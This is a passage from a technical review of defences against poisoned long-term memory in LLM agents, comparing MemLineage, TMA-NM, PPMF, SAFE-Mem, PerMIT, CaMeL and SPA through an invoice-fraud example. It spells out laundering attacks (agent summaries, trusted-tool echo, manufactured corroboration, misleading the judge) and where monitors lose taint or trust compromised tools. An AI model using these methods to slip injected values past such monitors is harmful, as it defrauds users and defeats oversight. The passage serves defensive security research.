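Labeling each claim separately would help with the merged line in the notes file, because the payment day and the account number could have different labels. TRACE works at this level, linking each statement to its evidence. But agents don't usually store their notes as separate statements, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists combining claim-level provenance with the history of memories as work still to be done.

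### The derivation graph

MemLineage labels entries and links them in a graph. The graph has an edge from entry p to entry c if p was in the model's context when the agent wrote c. Each edge has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which stands for the influence of p on c. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to estimate it:

- Count every entry that the agent had retrieved, and every tool result in the context, as a full influence with a weight of 1. This is cheap and misses the least, but it also links many notes to sources they owe nothing to.
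- Ask a second language model, the judge, how strongly each parent influenced the meaning of the new entry. This requires an extra model call for each write.
- Add up the attention that the agent's model paid to the parent while writing. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide. Ouyang and Hou have not yet tested it.

The software then gives the new entry the worst trust level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold, τ:

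trust(c) = the largest value of trust(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

A higher number means less trust. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the agent writes two notes on Monday, with these invented weights:

| Note | Weight of the user's request (trust 0) | Weight of the invoice (trust 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's account number | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3, external |
| The user likes PDFs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0, trusted |

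This is the distinction that the four-rule policy can't make. It depends entirely on the weights, because with the first method both notes would have an edge of weight 1 from the invoice and both would be external. (Applied literally, the formula never creates the two "derived" levels, because an entry can only copy a level that one of its parents already has. A summary of an external document comes out as external, as it does in Ouyang and Hou's own results. This makes no difference to security, since the system treats levels 2 and 3 alike when it decides on an action.)

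Ouyang and Hou prove a theorem they call Untrusted-Path Persistence. If a chain of entries starts at one with a trust level of 2 or 3, and every edge along it has a weight above τ, then the last entry also has a level of 2 or 3. The chain can be any length and cross any number of sessions. The proof goes one edge at a time. If an entry has a level of at least 2 and the edge to the next entry has a weight above τ, the next entry's level is the maximum of a set of values that includes the first entry's level, so it can't be lower.

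The theorem depends mainly on its condition on the edges. It doesn't show that the weights reflect real influence, or that the software has recorded every edge. MemLineage's connection to LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for building agents, could miss an edge if it works as described. It keeps a list of the entries from the agent's most recent retrieval and uses them as the parents of the next entry the agent writes. If the agent retrieves the Acme note, searches its memory for something else, and then writes, the second search will have replaced the first list. The Acme note is still in the context and can influence what the agent writes. It would not become a parent, though, whereas under the four-rule policy the session would have stayed tainted.

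### How a long chain loses its taint

To see how the threshold behaves over several steps, Ouyang and Hou tried a schedule in which the weight falls with each link. The K-th link has this weight:

w(K) = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

| Link | Weight | Above a threshold of 0.3? | Above a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes | No |
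| 5 | 0.22 | No | No |

With a threshold of 0.3, the taint passes through four links and disappears at the fifth. The fifth note has no parent above the threshold, so it becomes trusted even though the agent wrote it from an untrusted note. Any note derived only from the fifth will be trusted too. A developer who tested only single links, with a weight of 0.9, would have thought a threshold of 0.3 very safe.

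A higher threshold therefore gives weaker protection. To keep the taint through five links on this schedule, the threshold must be below 0.216. Ouyang and Hou recommend 0.10 or less, but only because that was the next value down in their tests. Keeping the taint through ten links would require a threshold below about 0.036. At such low values, almost any contribution from a tainted parent passes on the taint, so the PDF note in the earlier example, with a weight of 0.1 from the invoice, would also be marked external.

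Ouyang and Hou call the schedule of falling weights realistic, but they wrote it into a script as an assumption and did not measure it with a real judge. The judge compares each note only with its immediate parents, so an account number that the agent copies faithfully five times might well score as high at the fifth link as at the first. Still, the calculation shows that a single low score anywhere in the chain is enough to lose the taint.

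When no parent passes the threshold, MemLineage marks the entry as trusted by default, so an attacker can obtain a trusted entry by getting the judge to score every parent low. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative because it doesn't assign an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but they acknowledge that it is the most permissive setting for later actions.

To make this harder, the software passes the parents' text to the judge as quoted data, tells the judge to treat it as such, and sends at most 20 parents and 2,000 characters of each. The length limit prevents an attacker from overwhelming the judge with text, but it could also hide evidence. If the account number appears on the third page of the invoice, it may be cut off, and the judge may then rate the invoice as having little influence on the note. When the judge's service is unreachable, the software records a low weight.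 Ouyang and Hou describe this as the safe response, but under their own rule a low weight removes taint.

The alternative is to fail closed, so that an entry with no strong parent counts as untrusted. Ouyang and Hou compared their default settings with stricter ones in three scripted cases:

- The agent writes a note without recording its untrusted parent. By default the harmful action goes ahead. The strict setting refuses sensitive actions that rest on an entry without parents.
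- The untrusted parent has a weight of only 0.2 beside strong trusted parents, and the threshold is 0.3. The action goes ahead by default. It fails if any positive weight from an untrusted parent counts.
- The taint fades over five links, as in the table. A lower threshold for long chains of summaries stops the action.

Of the four harmless tasks Ouyang and Hou considered, only the simplest would fail under the strict settings. In that task, the user directly stores a reminder to send an email and the agent later acts on it. The user's own entry has no parents, so the first strict setting blocks the action unless the user confirms it again. Ouyang and Hou worked out these results from the rules, not from trials with users. They acknowledge that the defence still needs a full test against attacks that adapt to it.

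### Five verdicts on an action

When the agent retrieves an entry, MemLineage puts markers around the text that give its identifier and trust level. When the model requests a sensitive tool call, such as a payment, the gate (MemLineage's name for the part that acts as the monitor) finds the marked entries to which the call's arguments refer. It reads the markers directly and doesn't ask the model where the arguments came from. It then gives one of five verdicts:

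- Allow: no untrusted entry lies behind the arguments, and the call goes ahead.
- Deny: an untrusted entry does, and the gate refuses the call.
- Require user: the gate asks the user to decide.
- Strip and retry: the gate removes the untrusted entries from the prompt and asks the model to try again.
- Repair and retry: the gate replaces the untrusted argument with a value from a source that may supply it, and records both the old source and the new one.

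The developer chooses among the last four. For repair, the developer lists which sources may supply each argument. For example, the recipient of a payment could come from a trusted bill or a fresh request from the user, but not from a note from an outside document. In the Acme case, the gate would find the attacker's account number in Tuesday's payment, trace it to an external entry and look for an approved alternative, such as the supplier's details in the user's list of payees. It would pay the real Acme if it found one, and refuse the payment if the invoice was the only source.

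Unlike the four-rule policy, this gate can allow a payment when untrusted text is in the context but has supplied none of the arguments. However, the gate has to match arguments to entries correctly, and it can miss untrusted text that influences the agent's choice without supplying an argument. For example, the note "Acme has changed banks, so use the newer of the two accounts" could lead the agent to choose the wrong one of two trusted account numbers.

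### What the tests show

Ouyang and Hou's main test is a scripted harness, a program that runs each attack in fixed steps without a language model. It covers three types of attack. In the first, modelled on AgentPoison, the attacker plants entries under an unregistered key, and a particular phrase in a later question triggers their retrieval. In the second, modelled on MemoryGraft, a false record of past experience enters memory through a permitted route and carries the agent's own signature. In the third, which they call sleeper-via-derivation, the attacker plants material in an outside source, the agent summarises it, and the summary later prompts a harmful action.

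| Defence | AgentPoison type | MemoryGraft type | Sleeper-via-derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures and log only | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| MemLineage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The harness shows that the software follows its rules and that signatures alone don't stop laundering. Ouyang and Hou ran it 1,000 times with identical results, but it has no randomness, so the repetition adds no evidence about real attacks. The script also sets in advance each entry the agent writes and that entry's parents, so it can't show how often a real model would launder an attacker's text, whether a real judge would notice the connection, or how an attacker would adapt to the defence. MemLineage gave every parent a weight of 1 in these tests, so they don't show whether estimated weights can separate the account number from the PDF note.

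In a smaller test with real models, the agent summarised an external document about a supplier in the first session and retrieved only the summary in the second. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the harmful email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model sent it, but the samples are small, and for both models the 95% confidence intervals with and without the defence overlap. GPT-5.2 never attempted the email under any defence, so its results can't be used to judge MemLineage.

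Ouyang and Hou also connected the gate to AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, and used six pairings of a banking task with an attack. With GPT-5.3-Codex in its normal configuration, the attack succeeded in only one of the six without MemLineage and in none with it. To get a clearer difference, they told the agent to treat workflow records in tool results as trusted instructions and wrote the attacks to look like such records:

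| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Signatures only | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| MemLineage, deny | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| MemLineage, strip and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| MemLineage, repair and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

The fall from six to zero is evidence that the gate works even when the model follows every injected instruction. It doesn't show how the gate would work with persistent memory, because each AgentDojo task runs in a single session and the benchmark has no long-term store. The gate got its trust labels from the researchers' connecting software, not from a derivation graph built up over time.

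The repair results need a similar qualification, because the trusted values that the gate substituted for the attacker's came from the benchmark's record of correct answers. A real assistant would have to get them from a bank's invoice system or a verified list of contacts, and developers would have to label those sources when they connected them. The other figures show why a plain refusal serves the user poorly. Denying the attacker's payment did not change the completion rate, and removing the untrusted text led the model to request the same blocked payment repeatedly.

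A further scripted comparison tested this gate, which checks each argument separately, against a broader one that refuses any sensitive action when there is untrusted text in the context. The test used 13 sensitive actions, including payments, emails and file access, in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together. The broader gate completed none of them. The gate that checked each argument blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and still completed nine of the actions. It did not complete the other four because it had no trusted value to replace the attacker's.

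## Tying a memory's authority to its origin

MemLineage decides how far to trust a note partly by estimating what influenced it, and an attacker can try to lower that estimate. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes basing a note's authority, meaning its power to justify an action, on the channels through which its content first reached the agent. Even an attacker who writes every word of an emailed invoice can't make it arrive as input typed by the user.

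### Laundering and malleable defences

Louck describes three ways to hide the untrusted origin of a memory:

- The agent's own summary. The agent rewrites the Acme invoice in its own words. The note looks harmless, and the record linking it to the invoice may disappear.
- Trusted-tool echo. The agent passes the account number to a trusted tool, for example to check its format, and the tool's reply repeats the number. A note based on the reply appears to come from the tool.
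- Manufactured corroboration. The attacker plants the same account number in an email, a web page and a shared document, so that several notes seem to agree.

In none of these cases has the user or any other trusted party decided to accept the number.

Louck then defines a weakness that many defences share. A defence D gives each memory x one of three labels, ordered untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted. (This order puts the most trusted label at the top, the reverse of the one used for taint.) Let τ stand for any sequence of the three laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some x and τ:

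D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x)

A defense is malleable if an attacker can raise a memory's label by laundering the memory. A filter that judges a note by its wording is malleable because a summary can remove the suspicious wording. The four-rule policy of Das and colleagues is not malleable as long as the monitor observes every read, because it marks everything the agent writes in a tainted session as tainted. But it never lets a tainted value justify an action, even when the value is correct, whereas Louck's design provides a way for such a value to do so.

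The term comes from research on programming languages. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) describes endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it, and sets conditions on when a program may do this. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) informally explains one condition as requiring that whoever supplies a value can already read it. For example, a bidder in an auction shouldn't be able to submit a bid they can't read, since it might be a copy of a rival's. This condition links trust to secrecy, and Louck's design has no secrecy labels, so it adopts the general aim that untrusted data can't bring about its own promotion, but not the original conditions.

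### How TMA-NM decides

Louck calls the design TMA-NM, for Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable. When the agent writes an entry, the monitor records its origin and assigns the entry a class. Content from outside gets "none", the agent's own writing gets "inform", and content from the user or a trusted tool gets "act". As Bhattarai and Vu recommend, the monitor bases the class on the channel the content came through, never on the text.

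A memory entry derived from several sources takes the lowest authority among them. The monitor doesn't track data inside a tool, so it treats a tool's output as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and every input to that call was trusted. This rule handles the format checker in the echo example.

When the agent requests an action with consequences, the monitor follows these steps:

1. Identify the value that matters for security, such as the account to be paid.
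2. Find the untrusted entries in the context that led to this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted parties that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. If the user has freshly approved this exact action, use up the approval and allow the action.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

Steps 3 and 4 are forms of endorsement. Parties count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared data source. The user's approval is a single-use token that covers the tool, the value, the amount, the time and a random number. If the account number changes after the user approves the payment, the approval is void.

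In the Acme example, the invoice arrives by email on Monday, so the monitor labels it untrusted and the agent's note inherits the label. On Tuesday the agent asks to pay account 12345678. That number traces back to the note, so the monitor looks for confirmation. Suppose the company's supplier register and its bank's payee-checking service both hold Acme's real account number. Neither then confirms the attacker's. The user's request to pay the invoice doesn't name an account, so it doesn't count as approval of this one. The monitor refuses the payment unless the user confirms the number.

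If the invoice had been genuine, the register and the bank would both have confirmed the account number, and the payment would have gone through without a question. The four-rule policy would have blocked that payment. Under TMA-NM, a tainted note about PDF reports would have made no difference, because it didn't lead to the account number.

A lot therefore depends on step 2. Louck acknowledges that a deployed monitor would have to work out which remembered value the agent used, and that one of the supporting studies did this by comparing text, which an attacker could evade. The agent might also assemble an account number in its context from fragments in several notes. To solve the first problem, Louck proposes attaching an unforgeable token to each value, but leaves this to future work.

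Origin and derivation are also not fully separate, because the monitor can give Monday's note the invoice's label only if it detects that the note derives from the invoice. TMA-NM follows derivation too, but it uses a rule that errs towards distrust instead of estimating influence.

### What the theorems cover

Louck described the design in TLA+, a language for modelling systems, and used a program that checks every state the model can reach. The security condition is that no memory of untrusted origin justifies an action with consequences unless two independent trusted parties or a fresh user approval endorse it. Louck states three theorems:

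- Insufficiency: a monitor that decides from a note's content, or from a derivation link that changes in the content can break, violates the condition. The checker found a three-step attack in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- Necessity: if the monitor doesn't record origin when the agent writes an entry, the condition fails.
- Sufficiency: if authority depends on origin and only the two forms of endorsement can raise it, the condition holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

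The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions. That is enough to show that a design can fail, since one counterexample will do. It is weaker support for the sufficiency theorem, which is meant to hold for memories of any size. (The necessity theorem is also a statement about this model. An agent that never acted on its memory would be safe without recording anything.)

To extend the sufficiency theorem, Louck found a property that includes the security condition and that every possible step preserves. The checker confirmed this for the small model, even when starting from states that can't arise in practice. Louck argued only by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference, and a full machine-checked proof is still to come.

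All three theorems assume that the monitor labels every channel correctly. They don't show how a developer can achieve that.

### The eight-model benchmark

Louck's benchmark covers 12 fields, such as finance, travel and healthcare, and five types of action, such as payments and changes to settings. Louck ran it on eight models from six companies, most of them released in 2025. The results below are percentages across all eight models. The laundering column averages the three methods. The last two columns show how often the defence allowed a legitimate action based on outside information without asking the user.

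| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundering succeeds | Allowed when two trusted sources agree | Allowed when no trusted source agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Derivation tracking | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Louck wrote a simple rule to represent each class of defence instead of running the rival systems. The rule for information-flow control treats everything in memory as clean, so it performs exactly as if there were no defence. Jiang and colleagues point out that this result doesn't show that every deployment of FIDES or a similar system would fail.

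The 47% average success rate reported for laundering under derivation tracking needs similar caution. Without a defence, laundering succeeded 74% of the time through the agent's summary, 68% through a tool echo and 61% through false corroboration. Derivation tracking stopped the false corroboration. If it had no effect on the other two, the average would be (74 + 68 + 0) / 3, or 47%, as reported. This follows from the set-up, in which laundering breaks an entry's link to its untrusted source and the rule trusts any entry without such a link. The benchmark therefore shows what happens when a system loses the link, but not how often MemLineage would lose it.

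TMA-NM's zeros also follow from its rules, as long as the labels are correct. The models could affect only whether the agent attempted the harmful action, so the results are best read as a check that the software does what the theorems describe.

In a smaller comparison on three models, Louck asked whether derivation tracking would work if it distrusted entries with unclear origins:

| Rule for unclear origins | Agent's summary succeeds | Tool echo succeeds | Legitimate actions with unclear origin allowed |
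|---|---|---|---|
| Allow by default | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| Deny by default | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Denying by default resembles the strict setting that Ouyang and Hou considered for MemLineage. It stops laundering by summary but also blocks legitimate work. It does not stop the tool echo, because that entry has a clear link to a trusted tool. TMA-NM stops the echo by checking what went into the tool.

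Louck also removed parts of TMA-NM one at a time. Without the record of origin, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence, at rates of 44% for blatant attacks, 28% for disguised ones and 22% for those written with knowledge of the defence. Without endorsement by trusted parties, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the tamper-evident log of the monitor's decisions changed neither rate, because the log exists for later audits.

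Finally, Louck tested the monitor with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. The monitor kept the labels and confirmation count in its own record, outside Mem0's text. Across six models, half of 96 attacks succeeded without a defence, and none succeeded with TMA-NM. The agent carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions in both cases. This suggests that labels can survive a real memory system's rewriting, although the test used only two attack scenarios and two legitimate ones.

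### Notes with more than one source

A single label per entry works badly for a merged note such as "pay Acme on Fridays, account 12345678". Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give each claim in a note its own authority. Their principle is non-amplification, which means that rewriting content must never give it more authority than its source had. If claim q in note m rests on the observations o₁ to oₙ, then:

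authority(q, m) ≤ the lowest of authority(o₁), …, authority(oₙ)

The only exception is when the platform has recorded a trusted decision, such as a user's confirmation, that raises the claim's authority for the same user, target, type of risk and scope.

The PPMF system has six levels of authority: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Looking something up requires only external authority, while opening a saved workflow requires user history. Sending, deleting, buying and changing a password require the user's confirmation. In the Acme note, the payment day keeps its user-history authority, but the account number stays external and can't justify a payment. Unlike TMA-NM, PPMF doesn't let agreement between two trusted sources replace the user's confirmation, so it would ask the user about a genuine new supplier even if the register and the bank agreed.

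To find which claims support a tool call, PPMF compares the call's arguments with the accounts, addresses and files recorded for each memory. If the match is partial or missing, PPMF treats every retrieved memory as support and applies the lowest authority among them. This is the safe choice, but it makes the check as broad as a single label on the whole session.

Without a defence, notes written by Qwen2.5-14B led to the attacker's action in 28 of 30 invented cases. PPMF blocked all 30 attacks and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. The user's confirmation was already on record for those 12, so the test didn't measure how often users would have to give it. In separate tests with notes written by the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, 99.0% of the notes presented outside content as something like the user's own history, but only 8.3% of attacks succeeded. An agent's memory can therefore be full of laundered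 notes even if few attacks have worked so far.

Xu and colleagues also damaged the records PPMF relies on. When 20% of the provenance records were missing, no attack succeeded, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, because PPMF can't detect a false record.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, compared separate labels for each memory with one label for everything. They built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact or preference, and in the other the same statement comes only from a source without the authority to settle the matter. The later task is identical, so the agent should act in the first case but not in the second. The table gives averages over seven models:

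| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The note alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| A note that names its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The note, labelled by the least trusted source in the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The note with its own correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |

Given only the note, the models did not distinguish between the two cases. Labelling the whole conversation, which resembles session-level taint, prevented harmful actions only by preventing nearly all actions. Labelling individual notes preserved the useful actions. Labelling each note and also naming its source in the note reduced unauthorised actions further, to 2.7%.

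Those labels were correct by design, so Zhan and colleagues also tested labels that software assigned. A model picked the message that best supported each memory, and fixed rules turned the sender's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero of 350 cases, and authorised ones stayed at about 40%. However, the model chooses the supporting message by reading the text, which an attacker could try to write so that it misleads the model. This step is therefore malleable in Louck's sense.

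### When a trusted tool repeats a lie

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied laundering in a different kind of memory. The system, Nous, doesn't store a fact as a sentence. For each attribute, such as which database a project uses, it stores a probability for every possible value and updates these as reports arrive. Each report has a reliability r between 0 and 1. If there are two possible values, a report in favour of one of them multiplies its odds by:

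r / (1 − r)

Judged by wording alone, confidently worded false reports scored 0.96 for reliability and hedged ones 0.25. Singh therefore uses the lower of two scores, one for the wording and one for the channel. With a channel score of 0.5 or less, each report multiplies the odds of a value by at most 1, so repetition can't make a false value more likely. With a channel score of 0.6, each confidently worded report multiplies the odds by 1.5, and 50 reports multiply them by about 640 million. Singh's simulations were consistent with this arithmetic. With a channel score of 0.2, 50 false reports never overturned a belief based on four trusted ones, and the defence began to fail above a score of about 0.55.

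Singh then sent the same false reports through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data. The reports inherited the tool's high score, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. When the reports kept the low score of their original source, the success rate returned to zero. Singh set these scores by hand and didn't build the taint tracking that would assign them automatically. The result therefore shows that a system needs such tracking, but not that anyone can yet do it reliably.

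Giving a channel a low score of 0.3 also reduced accuracy, from 100% to 54% on average, when the correction that arrived through it was true. The rule can't distinguish a correct report from a false one if both come from the same untrusted channel.

### PerMIT's two theorems

PerMIT, a system by Jiang and colleagues, keeps untrusted memory away from the main model until someone approves it. Only what the user types and what has been approved count as trusted. Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about the system.

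Under the first, Action Integrity, every value passed to a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value the user approved, character for character, for that tool. PerMIT's approvals can be reused, unlike TMA-NM's.

The other theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs in which the user types the same things and the model makes the same random choices, but the untrusted content differs. Let DT be the complete record of what the system displays for approval and what the approver decides, and let Beh be the model's operations, tool calls and replies. Then:

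DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) ⇒ Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2)

Untrusted text can thus affect the model's behaviour only by changing the displayed record. A hidden instruction in the invoice does not affect the agent's actions unless it affects a preview, a displayed value or a decision. This is stricter than TMA-NM, which restricts actions but lets the model read untrusted notes.

Jiang and colleagues used Lean 4, a program for verifying proofs, to check both theorems for runs of any length. This is stronger evidence about the design than Louck's automatic checks, which cover only a small model. The Lean proofs cover the single-user version but not the one in which users share memories, and they leave out some of the handling of grouped approvals. Like Louck's theorems, they don't show that a deployed program matches the model. Action Integrity also assumes that every approval reflects what the user wants,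 which a language model acting as approver can't guarantee.

On Das and colleagues' benchmark, PerMIT was much more usable than the four-rule policy. When each of four models approved its own requests, no attack succeeded, and the harmonic mean for ordinary tasks was 79–90%, compared with zero for the four-rule policy. An approver that accepted everything let through 10% of attacks on two of the models and none on the others. PerMIT retrieves memories differently from the systems it was compared with, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test its retrieval without the approval step, so some of its advantage may come from better retrieval.

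### Compromised channels

Louck accepts that TMA-NM depends on correct channel labels, and presents its two-confirmation requirement as a way to limit the damage from one compromised channel. In tests on three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted party could not get a false value confirmed. An attacker who controlled two independent parties succeeded 67% of the time, and requiring three confirmations reduced this to zero. If the two parties shared an administrative domain, TMA-NM counted them as one and the attack failed.

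These tests concern parties that vouch for a value from an untrusted memory. But the monitor requires no confirmation if the value came from a trusted tool. Suppose an attacker breaks into the company's supplier register and changes Acme's account number. The agent looks up the number, the monitor finds no untrusted entry behind it, and the payment goes through. The two-party rule gives no protection in this case, so the attacker needs to compromise only one channel. Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk.

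The attacker may not need to break in. Suppose an employee copies the account number from Monday's invoice into the register, and on Tuesday the agent looks up Acme's account there. The monitor trusts the result because the register is on the approved list and the only input, the supplier's name, came from the user. As in Singh's test, the attacker's number has passed through a trusted tool, but here the untrusted input went in before the call that the monitor checks. To prevent this, the register would have to store the number's origin with it. PerMIT avoids the problem by treating all tool output as untrusted, so someone has to approve values even from reliable tools.

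Even correct labels on individual messages may not be enough. According to *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), when an agent condenses a long conversation, it can repeat, reorder or lose a user's messages, and a check based only on origin can miss these changes.

### When there is no second source

A large company may have both a supplier register and a bank that checks payees, but someone paying a plumber for the first time probably has only the plumber's invoice. In that case, TMA-NM asks the user for approval. Louck has not measured how often this would happen in practice. If it happens with most new payments, the system's safety depends on whether people check account numbers before approving the payments.

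Relaxing the rule to accept a single source would be risky. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that memory systems can turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated statement that an agent then obeys. An attacker can also write confidently from the start, so preserving the original hedging would not solve the problem. The paper concludes that no single memory should be enough to justify a decision, and that only a redundant source lets an agent tell good memories from bad ones.

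PerMIT's shared version counts approvals from other users as additional sources. Once enough distinct users have approved an entry for a particular tool, others can use it without checking it themselves. In trials with communities of up to 90 agents, an entry needed ten approvals, and none of 12 planted attacks received that many. This could work for common knowledge, such as how to fix a phone's network settings. It is unlikely to help with the plumber's account number, which few other users could check.

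### Answers based on untrusted memory

If the user asks for Acme's account number to pay by hand, TMA-NM lets the agent answer from the tainted note, as long as it shows where the information came from. Louck excludes such answers from the guarantee and reports that untrusted memories still biased answers under every defence in the benchmark, including TMA-NM.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, measured this on four models using Dash and colleagues' attack cases. Without a defence, the agent's answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory in 10.9–49.8% of cases. They tried two interpretations of TMA-NM. The first withheld everything derived from outside content. The attack rate fell to 0.5–2.7%, but the agent could recall only 2.0–9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember, compared with 71.5–79.5% without a defence. Most of those requests had reached the agent alongside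 outside content. The second interpretation, which is closer to Louck's procedure, checked only values that matter for security, and the attack rate was 39.4%.

Li and colleagues compared TMA-NM with their own system, and the stricter interpretation goes further than Louck's description. Still, the results put the benchmark's 100% figure for legitimate actions in context. Louck's figure counts actions that two trusted sources had confirmed, but much of what people want from memory is ordinary recall.

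The SAFE-Mem system makes a claim's authority depend on how the agent uses it. It ranks five uses from weakest to strongest by how much they bind the agent: a description of what a source said, a fact about someone or something, a preference, a rule and a permission. Each claim belongs to one of these levels, and each source has a highest level it may establish. The agent can use the claim only up to the lower of the two. It can use outside text only as a description of what the source said, unless the user explicitly asks the agent to keep it. With SAFE-Mem, 1.5–6.2% of attacks succeeded, and the agent recalled 83.1–86.3% of what users had asked it to remember.

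In the Acme case, if the user asked the agent to pay without giving an account number, SAFE-Mem would refuse the call, because the attacker's number, 12345678, appears only in a description. The agent could still report that the invoice lists that account. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a false statement remains a valid answer to a question about what its source said. The user would have to decide whether to believe the invoice.

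## Reusing stored results without showing them to the planner

Besides PerMIT's approval step, another way to stop untrusted memory from steering an agent is to let the agent use a stored value without showing it to the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions. On Tuesday the planner could write a step such as "pay the account saved from Acme's invoice", and ordinary software would fill in the number. The planner would never read the attacker's text, so it couldn't follow instructions in it, and using the note would not have to taint the whole session.

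Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores each result under a name such as VAR1, and the privileged model is given only these names. To summarise an email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch it as VAR1, have the quarantined model summarise VAR1 as VAR2, and display VAR2.

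FIDES, a 2025 design by Costa and colleagues, hides a result only if showing it would change the session's label. The planner can pass the hidden value to a tool by name, which leaves the session's label unchanged, or inspect the value and take on the value's label. It can also have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the value and inspect only the answer. The attacker then controls at most one bit of what the planner sees, which is too little to hold an instruction.

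When stored text does enter the model's context, loading it has to count as an untrusted read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models an attack on ChatGPT in which a web page plants an instruction in memory and the attacker receives data through the image-fetching tool. The modelled defence withdraws this tool whenever the agent reads a web page and restores it at the start of each session. It leaves the tool available when the application loads the memory, so the attack succeeds. Dongol proves that treating the load like any other untrusted read removes every leak the planted instruction could add, assuming each such instruction triggers a single call.

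### Influence on the plan and on an argument

Hiding untrusted text from the planner protects the plan (which tools the agent calls and in what order) but not the arguments, the values passed to those tools. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a named boss. If the assistant fixes its plan before reading the calendar, text hidden there can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

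The Acme attack also works through an argument, the account number.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, deals with both kinds of influence. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses the example of a request to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder. In the original two-model design, an attacker who controls the email can make the quarantined model return a different address, which the privileged model will use without seeing it. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which others. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value has tags for its sources and for who may read it, and a policy checks the tags before every tool call. Because Bob's address derives from the email, CaMeL sends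 the reminder only if the address is already trusted, and otherwise can ask the user.

CaMeL and FIDES both work within a single session, and FIDES lost its labels when Ahad and colleagues tested it across two sessions. Girrens and Wang's SPA applies the same ideas to results the agent stores for later requests.

### One plan for each request

SPA handles a request in five stages:

1. The planner receives the request, the list of tools, a record of earlier requests and descriptions of stored results.
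2. It writes one complete plan before any tool runs.
3. A checker works out the labels for every step and rejects the plan if any tool call breaks a policy.
4. An interpreter runs the accepted plan exactly as written.
5. SPA stores the results, with their labels and descriptions, for later requests.

A plan can contain six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, displaying something to the user, choosing between two branches, and repeating steps for each item in a list. Steps can refer to values but can't do arithmetic or run other code, so the checker can find every dependency by reading the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's use of Python makes its plans hard to check in advance, partly because value types aren't fixed until the program runs.

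If a plan fails the check, SPA ends the request. It doesn't send the planner the reason or allow another try, because a planner that kept revising a bad plan in response to errors might eventually get it accepted.

SPA divides each stored result into three parts. Monday's plan might fetch the Acme invoice and have the quarantined model extract the payment details, which SPA would store like this:

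| Part | Contents | Where SPA uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Payment details from the Acme invoice", the format of the result, and a link to Monday's request | In the planner's context |
| Value | Account 12345678, £480, due Friday | During execution only |
| Label | Private, untrusted | In the checker |

On Tuesday, the planner finds the description and writes two steps: retrieve the payment details, then pay that amount to that account. The plan contains no text from the invoice, so an instruction hidden in the invoice can't alter the plan. The system retrieves the value only during execution, but the checker restores its label before then.

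### Checking the labels

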